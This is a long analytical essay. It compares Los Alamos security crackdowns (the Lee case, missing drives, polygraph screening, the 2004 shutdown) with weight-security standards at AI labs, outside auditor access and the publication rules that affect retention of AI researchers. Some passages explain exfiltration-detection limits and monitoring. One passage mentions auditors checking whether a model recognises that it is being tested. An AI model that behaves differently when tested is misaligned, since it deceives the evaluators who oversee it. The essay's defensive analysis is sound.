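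The committee knew of no study that traced recent losses of secrets to scientific exchange with foreigners. The only foreign national it could name who had spied while working at a weapons laboratory was Klaus Fuchs, more than fifty years earlier. But the committee had not seen the classified assessments, and an undetected theft would not appear in any study. The committee recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning the department should guard weapon designs closely and mostly leave unclassified research alone.

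### The missing hard drives

The next scandal gave critics of the laboratories a stronger case. On May 7, 2000, staff at Los Alamos noticed that two hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards, were missing from a vault. The drives belonged to a team trained to disarm nuclear devices and held information that could have helped a hostile state design a weapon. Staff were supposed to report such a loss within eight hours, but senior managers heard nothing until June 1. The drives turned up on June 16 behind a photocopier. John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary, recalled in Issues in Science and Technology's *Science and Security at Risk* that investigators had already searched that area twice.

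Some employees told Baker and Hamilton, whom the energy secretary had asked to review the loss, that the drives didn't count as missing until colleagues had made sure that another laboratory didn't have them for an exercise. Baker and Hamilton thought that anyone who considered a three-week delay acceptable either didn't understand the rules or didn't respect them. Their criticism seems fair, and the employees' attitude is the sort that makes outsiders want stricter rules.

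Yet Baker and Hamilton found some of the rules unworkable. Some employees couldn't run programs they needed that took longer than the time between bathroom breaks, presumably because nobody was allowed to leave a running computer unattended.

They also thought that fear was making security worse. FBI agents had put crime-scene tape in the workplace, prosecutors had questioned staff before a grand jury, and some scientists had taken out second mortgages to pay their lawyers. One employee recalled that officials had encouraged people to report more violations a few years earlier, then "started coming after us" when reports increased. Another no longer wanted to talk to anybody about security. If a laboratory punishes people for reporting mistakes, they will soon report fewer, even if they make just as many, so a drop in reported incidents is poor evidence that a crackdown has worked.

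Baker and Hamilton concluded that the hard-drive investigation, the Lee case and a recent fire at Los Alamos had together devastated morale and productivity. They based this on interviews and site visits and gave no measure of lost output. In August they held two round-table sessions with members of the weapons-design division and the emergency team, who were closest to the investigation. These people knew the most about its effects but were probably also more upset than the rest of the laboratory.

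### Did scientists leave or stay away?

John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, said that the Lee case had reduced applications for postdoctoral jobs, according to the Daily Bruin (2000). He also said there had been "some losses but not major outflows of people". Salon's *Secret costs* (2000), citing the New York Times, reported that fewer Asian and Asian American scientists were applying for or accepting jobs at Los Alamos, and that academic groups were calling for a boycott.

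Budget cuts explain some of the most dramatic figures better than security does. Fleck reported in *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting* (2000) that Sandia had hired fewer than 100 people that year, down from more than 400 the year before. A Sandia vice president attributed the drop to budget problems. She also said that recruiters were competing with companies offering stock options, and that spy scandals, polygraphs and travel restrictions had hurt morale. Congress had also cut, from 6% to 4%, the share of its budget that a laboratory could spend on research of its own choosing. A deputy director of Los Alamos called basic research "the hook" that drew people in.

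People who left gave mixed reasons too. Dave Rakestraw, who left Sandia after 12 years and co-founded a company, told HPCwire (2000) that the Lee prosecution had affected the laboratories, but he also described a more general decline in the laboratories as places to work. One employee told Baker and Hamilton that Los Alamos had lost half of its computing scientists in three years because of an "emphasis on punishment". This was only one person's remark, and computing scientists were also the people technology companies most wanted to hire.

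A drop among Asian applicants is better evidence of harm from the Lee case, because stock options and budget cuts should have affected applicants of every background, but the available staff counts can't confirm such a drop. The Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that minorities made up 18% of Livermore's staff in 1995 and 19% in 2000, with a slight increase in Asian Americans. The claimed boycott could still have happened, because the composition of a workforce changes slowly. If a group makes up 10% of a laboratory that replaces 5% of its staff each year, its share falls only to 9.5% after a year in which nobody from the group joins. Counts of applications and rejected job offers would show a boycott much sooner.

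### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The Department of Energy began planning polygraph tests in March 1999 for about 800 employees. Congress raised the number to 13,000 that October and to about 20,000 the next year, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003). A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. In a criminal inquiry the questions can concern a particular act, but an examiner who is screening staff has to ask vague questions, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information, and an honest person may not be sure of the answer.

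The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviewed the science for the government, shows what would happen if 10,000 employees took a polygraph test and 10 of them were spies. The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is better than the council thought real polygraph screening could achieve. An agency can set the test to be strict or lenient.

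| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

The strict test catches 80% of the spies and wrongly fails 16% of the innocent employees. Because the laboratory has 999 innocent employees for every spy, almost everyone who fails is innocent. Of the 1,606 people who fail, only 8 are spies, so a person who fails has about a 1 in 200 chance of being one.

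If *p* is the share of employees who are spies, *t* the share of spies who fail the test and *f* the share of innocent people who fail it, then (*f*/*t*) × (1 − *p*)/*p* innocent people fail for each spy caught. In the strict case, that is 0.2 × 999, or about 200. A better test reduces *f*/*t*, but (1 − *p*)/*p* depends only on how rare spies are. If half of the people tested were guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal case, (1 − *p*)/*p* would be 1, and the same test would fail one innocent person for every five guilty ones.

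The lenient test wrongly fails only 39 people, but it clears eight of the ten spies, and managers may then watch them less carefully. The National Research Council thought the department seemed to have chosen something close to this setting, because few of its tests produced a suspicious result. If so, the programme probably didn't put hundreds of loyal scientists under suspicion, but it probably would have missed most spies.

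The council accepted that even a lenient polygraph might deter a spy or prompt a confession, as long as people believe it works, but it also thought the laboratories could lose valuable staff who feared failing. It cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatized groups may react to the test as liars do. Asian American scientists had particular reason to worry about that after the Lee case.

The same arithmetic applies to any staff screening for rare offenders, including background checks and monitoring software. Suppose an AI lab has 5,000 employees, and its software wrongly flags each of them on one working day in a thousand. The lab will get five false alarms each working day, or about 1,250 a year, compared with perhaps one real theft. This is manageable if innocent employees can be cleared quickly. An alert about an unusual transfer lists the files, so a colleague can often see within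 minutes whether the employee needed them. A failed polygraph gives an investigator nothing similar to check. Doctors often follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but the council found that no more accurate test existed to follow a polygraph.

### The 2004 shutdown of Los Alamos

On July 16, 2004, the director of Los Alamos suspended all work except activities he considered critical. In the preceding weeks, a laser had partly blinded a student, and staff had reported two classified disks missing. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that, according to laboratory officials, employees in both cases had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened.

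Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and rated 341 of them, or 89%, as low-risk. Almost all of these had resumed by mid-August. Most of the 18 riskiest activities, which included work with nuclear materials or classified disks, resumed between October and the following February. A few experiments ran under special supervision until May 2005.

The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that oversees it, gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO considered neither figure accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how employees spent their time.

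The estimates were so far apart partly because the laboratory and the agency counted idle time differently. In an invented example, a unit has labour costs of $10,000 a day, and 90% of its activities stop for 20 days and the rest for 120 days. The laboratory weighted each stoppage by its share of the activities, which would give $300,000. The agency treated the whole unit as idle until its last activity resumed, which would give $1.2 million. The agency also included support costs that the laboratory mostly left out.

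The missing disks had never existed, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown*. This supports the people who thought security was lax, since a laboratory with a reliable inventory would have known which disks it had, though it also makes the shutdown look absurd. During the shutdown, Los Alamos destroyed about 15,000 disks and other removable devices and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central vaults. Its staff also identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, over 400 of which needed attention before work could restart. The cost of the shutdown therefore covered safety improvements as well as security, and nobody can say how much went to each.

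The shutdown delayed work on three nuclear weapons. The weapons programme changed only one major delivery date, but scientists had less time to analyse test results or repeat tests that went wrong. Almost all programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, according to their managers, who had some interest in reporting a recovery. GAO looked at programmes with deadlines, so its findings are good evidence that the shutdown did little lasting harm to planned work. They don't show what happened to exploratory research, where losing an idea doesn't cause a missed deadline.

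### What changed afterwards

Before the shutdown, Hamre had led a broader inquiry, the Commission on Science and Security, which reported in 2002. It found that scientists and security staff disagreed about which information needed protection and how much, but nobody in either group rejected the other's basic concern: scientists didn't think secrets were unimportant, and security staff didn't want scientists to stop talking to outsiders. The department had no system for comparing risks, so its security spending had "no underlying rationale" and the department did not consider the harm to science.

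The Commission on Science and Security wanted the department to use polygraphs mainly in investigations and only sparingly for screening. It also wanted laboratory directors to have some discretion over checks on foreign visitors to unclassified work, and managers to be able to use judgement in applying the "zero tolerance" policy on security mistakes. In his article for Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre described a few islands of sensitive work in an ocean of unclassified science. The department had applied its new measures to the unclassified science too, including at laboratories that did no classified work. It later said that it had begun to carry out 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations, according to the American Institute of Physics.

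In 2006 a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information from Los Alamos, the latest in a series of security incidents over almost a decade, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). By 2012 a National Academies committee judged that security at the weapons laboratories had improved enough that it no longer needed special attention. The committee was more worried that federal officials were micromanaging scientists, as Lab Manager's *Strained Relations Between NNSA and National Security Laboratories Threatens Quality* reported.

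Congress again restricted access by nationality in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. From April 2025, the act barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories unless they had a waiver. The ban did not cover the department's open-science laboratories, which fits the academies' advice to limit restrictions to narrow areas, but within the weapons laboratories it is much broader than they recommended. Foreign visitors without clearance already had no access to classified work, so the ban mainly affects unclassified research. It might still stop a visitor from recruiting staff or overhearing something useful, though escorting visitors might also prevent this.

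### The worst value for money

Screening thousands of employees by polygraph was probably the worst tradeoff. A strict test would have implicated far too many innocent people, and the lenient one that the department seems to have used would have missed most spies. Restrictions on unclassified laboratories were the next worst, since they slowed collaboration in places with few secrets to steal. Threatening to prosecute people for honest mistakes may have made security worse by discouraging them from reporting losses.

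The shutdown had the largest financial cost that anyone counted, but it left Los Alamos with far fewer disks to lose. The laboratory could have gained much of that benefit by keeping an accurate inventory, without stopping work. Baker and Hamilton had suggested encrypting the drives, putting bar codes on them and making people sign them in and out. These measures require little effort from scientists, and they would have helped with both the drives found behind the photocopier and the disks that never existed.

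Yearly counts of applications, job offers, refusals and resignations, broken down by field and citizenship, would be the best evidence of how many scientists the laboratories lost because of the crackdown. The counts would need a comparison group, and universities would be a better one than the department's open laboratories, which were subject to some of the same rules. For example, if applications to Los Alamos had fallen by 30% while applications for similar university jobs fell by 20%, applications to Los Alamos would have been about 12% lower than if they had followed the university trend (0.7 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.88).

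The department would also need records of how many foreign visits scientists requested, how long each check took and how many visits they gave up on. GAO asked it to make laboratories record the actual hours and support costs of any future shutdown, and the department broadly agreed. An AI lab that plans to tighten security could start keeping similar records a year beforehand to measure how its researchers work without the new rules.

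## Can researchers do their work without being able to copy the weights?

The hard drives at Los Alamos could go missing because people could carry them away. An AI lab can keep its weights on systems where researchers use them every day but can't copy them elsewhere. If most research is possible under those conditions, much of the conflict between security and openness over weights disappears, because a lab can guard its weights closely and still let colleagues talk freely.

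In 2024, RAND was optimistic that researchers could work without copying a model's weights, because it thought most uses of the weights don't require a person to be able to read the whole file. Someone testing a model needs its answers, and someone adapting it needs to be able to use the adapted version. But researchers at AI labs sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

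### From job to result

To build a secure research environment, a lab first moves every copy of the weights onto a small number of guarded servers. At RAND's SL3, staff can reach those servers only through software that offers a few simple operations and makes copying difficult.

To run an experiment, a researcher submits a job consisting of code and data. Someone tests, approves and digitally signs the code, so that the servers will reject it if anyone alters it later. The job runs next to the weights. Before the results leave, a person or a program checks that they are what the researcher asked for, such as a table of scores. A separate limit on outgoing data blocks large transfers, including any that the check let through by mistake.

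*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the 2026 draft for the highest security level, sets two boundaries. The outer one surrounds a network with no internet connection. The inner one surrounds "weight enclaves" within that network, which hold the most sensitive models and run only approved, signed code. Researchers can try unreviewed code elsewhere on the network, in confined machines with few privileges.

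Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a less strict system that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. To get temporary access to the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. This makes access rarer and easier to notice, but some employees can still get it, and Anthropic did not design these protections to stop those employees from stealing the weights.

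### Twenty-three days

At one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model out of a lab takes about 23 days, which gives the lab time to notice the transfer. If the lab's monitors have a 10% chance of detecting it on any given day, the chance of detecting it before it finishes is about 91% (1 − 0.9²³). At 100 megabytes per second, the transfer would take less than six hours.

The limit is useful because it doesn't depend on recognising a thief. The SL5 draft calls for hardware to enforce it, so that it still works when an attacker controls the software. The draft does not settle on a number, but says it should depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker. In 2025 Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and hoped to lower them until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult. Setting them had already forced the company to find out where its data was going,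 which helped it detect problems.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought a lab could impose them without hindering legitimate work, while others expected them to severely harm that work and provide little protection. The effect on research depends largely on what researchers need to export. One megabyte is about a million characters of plain English text, so a limit of one megabyte per second would hardly affect a team that exports only written answers.

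A limit on export speed would be a problem for a team studying what happens inside the model. Suppose the model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 numbers for every token it reads, and each number takes up two bytes. Recording all of them produces two megabytes per token. A recording of a million tokens, roughly the length of several novels, is then two terabytes, as large as the model, and would take just as long to export, 23 days. The team therefore has to analyse the recording inside the security boundary and take out only its findings. The SL5 draft recommends this approach, along with combining results and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave.

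None of this protects an algorithmic secret that fits on a page. Making the limit a thousand times stricter would make the environment almost useless for research and still delay a five-kilobyte page by only five seconds. A person checking the results might spot the page, but an employee who has read it can still remember what it says.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect security for methods to restrict daily work more than security for weights does. They also point out that a lab needn't protect both equally. It could aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its methods. At the second level, teams share sensitive research with those who need it but have no formal compartments. This would spare researchers most of the restrictions on conversation but would leave methods exposed to a capable intelligence service. Guarding the weights would still protect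 some methods, because someone who stole the weights could work out from them part of how the lab built the model.

### Where researchers would lose time

How much a security boundary around the weights hinders researchers depends on the task. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it.

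| Task | What the researcher needs | Likely source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training | To run code that changes all the weights, often on thousands of chips | Moving updates between sites |
| Debugging | To try a fix, see what happens and try another | Approval of each new version of the code |
| Fine-tuning | To supply examples and use the changed model | Little for standard methods, more for new ones |
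| Interpretability | To read and alter numbers inside the model | Approval of new code, and recordings too large to export |
| Testing | To send inputs and read answers | Little, unless the test needs the internet |

Debugging could suffer most. The SL5 draft forbids people to write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, so every change has to go through testing and signing. Suppose a researcher needs 20 ten-minute attempts to find a fault. That takes a little over three hours if no approval is needed, but 83 hours, or about ten working days, if each attempt also has to wait four hours for approval. The researcher could save time by submitting several possible fixes at once, but the result of one attempt often suggests the next.

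The lab can reduce the delay by letting researchers find most faults on a smaller, less sensitive model outside the enclave. This doesn't work when a fault appears only in the largest model. RAND accepts the consequences at SL5, where a lab would not be allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical problem.

Training one model at several sites would be difficult because the SL5 draft confines each enclave to one building and bars direct network links between enclaves. Developers have to keep the sites' copies of the model in step, and a single two-terabyte update would take 23 days to pass through the one-megabyte-per-second limit. The draft suggests that staff might carry encrypted drives between sites once a day, but it calls this speculative and says that training across sites may prove infeasible. A lab that can fit the whole run into one data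 centre avoids the problem.

Researchers would also have to wait for outside data. Under the draft, that data stays in a separate area until software has screened it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review what the software flags. A researcher couldn't download a newly published dataset and try it right away. The draft acknowledges that no existing screening is good enough against sophisticated attackers, so it's uncertain how much protection the delay would provide.

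### Working at the highest level

At the highest security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also restricts the room where researchers work. It requires everyone with access to the protected network to work in a shielded area without wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls, so a researcher could not ask a colleague at home to join a call and look at a puzzling result. Only people with the strictest vetting may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

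Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' equivalent level for methods is even harsher, with a ban on remote work on protected methods, limits on travel and possibly living quarters on site. One level down, they would ban AI coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems and would require staff to take holidays, partly because irregularities can come to light while someone is away.

Selling the model also makes it harder to isolate, because customers reach it over the internet. For this reason, RAND exempted models in commercial use from complete isolation and called for more research on protecting them. The SL5 draft is mainly for a lab whose AI is close to doing research by itself and is worth more in the lab's own work than as a product. A lab selling a less capable model would give up far more by isolating it.

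The nonprofit task force behind the draft wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, but doesn't want them to follow these rules yet. This is a sensible way to limit disruption to research, because preparing secure buildings and chips takes years but mostly doesn't slow researchers down.

Some protections should barely affect researchers. Confidential computing, for example, keeps the weights encrypted except inside the part of the chip using them, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as a next step, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. The SL5 draft still found gaps in commercial AI chips in 2026.

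### The missing measurement

No AI developer appears to have published a measurement of how much research it loses by keeping weights inside a security boundary. The available evidence is opinions and one company's statements about itself.

RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Some also insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others thought so small a number unnecessary or unworkable. RAND responded that the number would matter less with better interfaces, because people could use the weights without being able to copy them. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly agreed that strict protection of methods would have significant drawbacks, but disagreed about whether it was worth it.

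Anthropic is more positive, reporting that stricter reviews of changes to its most sensitive code had not significantly slowed engineering, partly because Claude helped to review routine changes. It gave no figures, and the statement covers code review, not the limits on access or outgoing data. The company later wrote that its Level 3 protections as a whole had proved feasible, which is encouraging, but feasible protections can still slow people down.

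Anthropic has published one figure on the burden of security. In May 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs. That includes security work the company would have done anyway, and it leaves out the time other employees spend waiting for approvals.

### Access for outside researchers

Outsiders usually have query-only access: they can send a model inputs and read its answers. They can use this to show that a model can do something dangerous, but failing to get a dangerous answer is much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 randomly chosen requests and gets no dangerous answers. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the standard 95% upper bound in this case is three divided by the number of requests). At that rate, a model that handles a million requests a day might give about a thousand dangerous answers.

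Auditors who can work with a model's internals can also fine-tune it to see whether an ability it seems to lack comes back with a little training, or search its activations for signs that it recognises a test. Interpretability methods are still unreliable, so a clean result from them doesn't prove the model is safe either. But auditors who can only query the model can't use any of these methods, which is a strong argument against treating query-only access as sufficient for a serious audit.

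An outsider doesn't need a copy of the weights for any of this. Developers have sold fine-tuning as an online service, in which customers upload examples and use the resulting model without receiving its weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs large models and lets academic researchers remotely read and change the models' internal values. It hosts models whose weights are already public, because its purpose is to share expensive computers. It is good evidence that remote interpretability research is practical, though its designers didn't have to keep the weights secret from users.

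A lab offering the same service for a secret model would reveal its architecture, because anyone who can record the numbers in every layer can tell how many layers there are and how wide they are. Anthropic withholds architecture even from METR's embedded evaluators. A lab could offer a narrower set of operations, for example by training a detector on the model's internal numbers and telling outsiders only how accurate the detector was. That would protect the design but prevent outsiders from trying methods the lab hadn't thought of.

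Query-only access is also risky, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on queries per account. The lab would need to set such limits for Kokotajlo's 10,000 outside researchers, but keep them high enough for a real investigation.

### How medicine handles the same problem

Medical researchers have worked under similar restrictions for years. A trusted research environment holds patient records on a secure system, where approved researchers can analyse but not download them. In OpenSAFELY, a British service created during the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers write their code using dummy data. The service then runs the code on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them.

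OpenSAFELY's checkers look for anything that could identify a patient, such as a table showing that two people in a small town have a rare disease. They can apply fairly clear rules, such as hiding very small counts. Checking for stolen weights can be simpler still, because the files are so large. Checking for training methods is much harder, since no rule separates a harmless graph from one that would let a competitor work out which approach succeeded. OpenSAFELY also publishes the code that researchers run, which helps the public see how they use the records, but an AI lab may want to keep its code secret.

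Researchers who use these health services complain about delays, which can run to months for permission to start and days for a check of the results. The wait for permission matters less to a lab's own employees, who need it only occasionally. Waiting for results could make research unworkable if every experiment needed a check, but many health services let researchers view results inside the environment and check only what researchers want to take out. An AI lab could do the same, since two terabytes of weights are far too much to memorise from a screen. Its researchers might then run dozens of experiments for every result they export.

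### Measuring the cost

A lab could measure how much the boundary hinders research by running a randomised trial with an older model whose weights it no longer needs to guard. It would collect real research tasks of all five kinds in the table and randomly assign half to the secure environment and half to the ordinary one. Researchers would first spend a few weeks learning the secure system, so that the results reflected its lasting effects rather than unfamiliarity. The lab would record how long each task took, how much of that time was waiting, and how many tasks people abandoned. Reviewers who didn't know which environment a researcher had used would judge the quality of the work.

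The trial would have to be large to detect a small slowdown. Suppose about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as a typical one. The lab would then need about 150 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% increase in completion time, and about 1,100 in each group for a 10% increase, which is close to the slowdown Aschenbrenner assumed.

AI agents could make the trial cheaper. The lab could give fresh copies of an agent the same debugging task hundreds of times in both environments, which it can't do with a person who remembers the answer. This would measure the delay caused by approvals and transfer limits. The lab would still need human researchers to find out whether people stop trying speculative ideas when each one requires a form. It should therefore also count how many experiments researchers start without a manager asking.

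## Do publication limits and secrecy cost a lab its researchers?

A researcher may be free to run any experiment she wants inside a lab's secure systems but unable to share the results outside the company. Scientists build their reputations on published papers, so critics of secrecy predict that labs which restrict publication will lose researchers or fail to hire them. Researchers have complained about the restrictions, but it is much harder to show that they leave because of them, since the labs that tightened their rules were changing in other ways at the same time.

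### How publication narrowed

In March 2023 OpenAI released a technical report on GPT-4 that gave the model's test scores but left out its size, architecture, data, training method and computing power. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons, but didn't say which applied to which omission.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. In August 2026, the data company Zeki still considered the rules a possible reason for researchers to lose interest in the lab.

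In 2025, Meta added an extra review for papers from its Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR), which had been freer to publish than most corporate labs. The Information reported that Meta wanted the group to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing work that could help competitors. A Meta spokesperson replied, "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", according to heise online's *FAIR*. Both accounts could be true, since an extra review can delay papers without stopping any.

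Less is known about how OpenAI and Anthropic review papers, but both disclose more about risks than methods. Examples include OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack and the METR reviews that Anthropic allowed. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress.

### Who can block a paper

A company's reviewer can approve a draft paper, ask for cuts, delay it or refuse it. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that DeepMind's researchers needed several approvals, which in practice can give each approver a veto. If three people each approve 90% of drafts, and their objections are unrelated, about 73% get through.

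A company might block a paper because it would help an attacker, help a competitor or embarrass the company. The last two reasons seem to have mattered a good deal at DeepMind. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the lab refused to publish some papers because they contained sensitive information about its Gemini models, and others because they contained comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the lab also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Security could justify delaying that work until OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses, but it can't justify suppressing a fair test because Gemini lost.

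These accounts originally came from the Financial Times, which spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Scientists know what happened to their papers, but not necessarily the reviewers' real reasons.

The competitive argument for secrecy is strongest for capability research, such as a cheaper way to train a model. Safety research is usually less useful to a rival trying to build a better product. But it often describes how the company's own model fails, which gives managers a reason to suppress it unrelated to trade secrets. The same is true of research on AI's social effects.

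In late 2020, before any of these rules existed, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the harms of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru objected and lost her job, in what she called a dismissal and Google called a resignation. It is one of the clearest cases of a lab losing a researcher over a publication review, and the dispute did not involve training secrets. A lab could avoid similar disputes by letting reviewers block safety and social-impact papers only for security reasons, which they would have to give in writing.

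### What scientists will give up to publish

Economists have tried to estimate how much scientists value publishing by looking at their pay. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers and compared the offers made to each person. Comparing salaries between open and secretive firms is less reliable, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

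Suppose a stronger scientist has three offers of $120,000 from firms that allow publishing and one of $150,000 from a firm that doesn't. A weaker scientist has one offer of $80,000 from a firm that allows publishing and three of $100,000 from firms that don't. Each would have to give up 20% of the higher salary to publish. But the jobs that allow publishing pay $110,000 on average and the others $112,500, so publishing appears to cost almost nothing, because most of the offers that allow it went to the stronger scientist.

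In its simplest form, the method fits log *w* = *a* + *bS* to the offers, where *w* is the salary, *a* is a separate constant for each person that accounts for their ability, *S* is 1 if the job allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* measures the discount. Stern found that offers with more scientific freedom paid less, even among jobs outside universities. Without the separate constants, this finding disappeared. The usual estimate of the discount is roughly 20 to 25%, but the sample was small, and a firm that allows publishing may also offer other things scientists like, such as more choice of projects.

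Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, addressed that last problem by asking 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in jobs that differed only in publishing opportunities. The answers varied widely. A significant share cared little about publishing, and some considered it a burden. People can misjudge how they would respond to a real offer, but the variation is hard to dismiss. Their larger survey, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), covered more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates and again found some who were unwilling to give up publishing.

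A secretive firm can therefore avoid paying much extra by hiring people who don't mind limits on publishing. But more able scientists cared more about publishing, so such a firm may end up with weaker staff. Sauermann and Roach concluded that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish.

Apple was known for keeping its AI research secret until December 2016, when Ruslan Salakhutdinov told a conference that his staff would be able to publish. Apple had recently hired him from Carnegie Mellon University to direct that research. The change is good evidence that Apple's managers thought secrecy was hurting recruitment. Outsiders can't tell whether they were right, or whether the new policy helped, without counts of applications and refused offers before and after the change.

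Frontier labs have since hired many top scientists while publishing less, which counts against a simple version of this conclusion. Pay is one reason scientists still join. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. A 25% discount on a $400,000 salary is $100,000, so an academic offered that much more to join a company could lose the right to publish and still be far better off financially.

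The AI job market also gives researchers a practical reason to publish. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by two to six percentage points over the next one to three years. A ban on publishing may therefore deter ambitious recruits but help a lab keep its existing staff by making them harder for rivals to find. Although Meta let its researchers publish the original Llama paper, more than half of those who wrote it left within months of its release, according to Fortune (2025).

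### Who has left

Comparisons of how well labs keep their staff often use two datasets. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many new employees were still at each company two years later. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies to count how many arrived for each one who left.

| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) |
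|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64%, for the whole company | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire's figures can't measure how the recent publication rules affected retention. They cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the two-year period over which retention was measured had ended before the Financial Times reported DeepMind's restrictions. The Meta figure also includes employees outside research, from advertising staff to lawyers. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that Anthropic and OpenAI are so small and young that their retention is hard to judge.

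Zeki's ratio is more recent, but it depends heavily on how fast a lab is growing. According to Nolan, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%. If two labs start with 1,000 people each and 10% of them leave in a year, the one growing at Anthropic's rate must hire 1,620 people, or about 16 for each departure. The one growing at DeepMind's rate must hire only 370, or fewer than four for each departure, even though both labs lost the same share of their staff.

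DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, linked the decline to the tighter publication rules. But the period begins about two years before reports of those rules appeared, and slower hiring would lower the ratio even if departures did not rise.

Some of the losses also look less serious when percentages are converted to headcounts. Specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind over a year and 15.6% of those who joined, which Zeki counts as a net loss. But at two arrivals for each departure, 200 joiners would include about 31 such specialists and 100 leavers about 19, so DeepMind would still be gaining them.

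Of the 29 people credited on the 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, 13 have left the company. If 78% of staff stay through each two-year period, about 54% remain after five years (0.78^2.5), so ordinary turnover would have removed about 13 of the 29. This is only a rough check, because established researchers may leave less often than recent recruits. The count also doesn't measure how much DeepMind lost, since the 13 include the Nobel laureate John Jumper.

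Jumper went to Anthropic. Of the people who left research and advanced engineering jobs at DeepMind over the year, 25% went there, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If secrecy had been their main complaint, few of them would have chosen Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep their methods secret.

Current and former employees gave Nolan (2026) other reasons for the exits in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, including rivals' offers, frustration at falling behind and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. Some described burnout, and one researcher said he had resigned over a Pentagon contract. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The engineer was complaining about losing control over what to study, which permission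 to publish would not have fixed.

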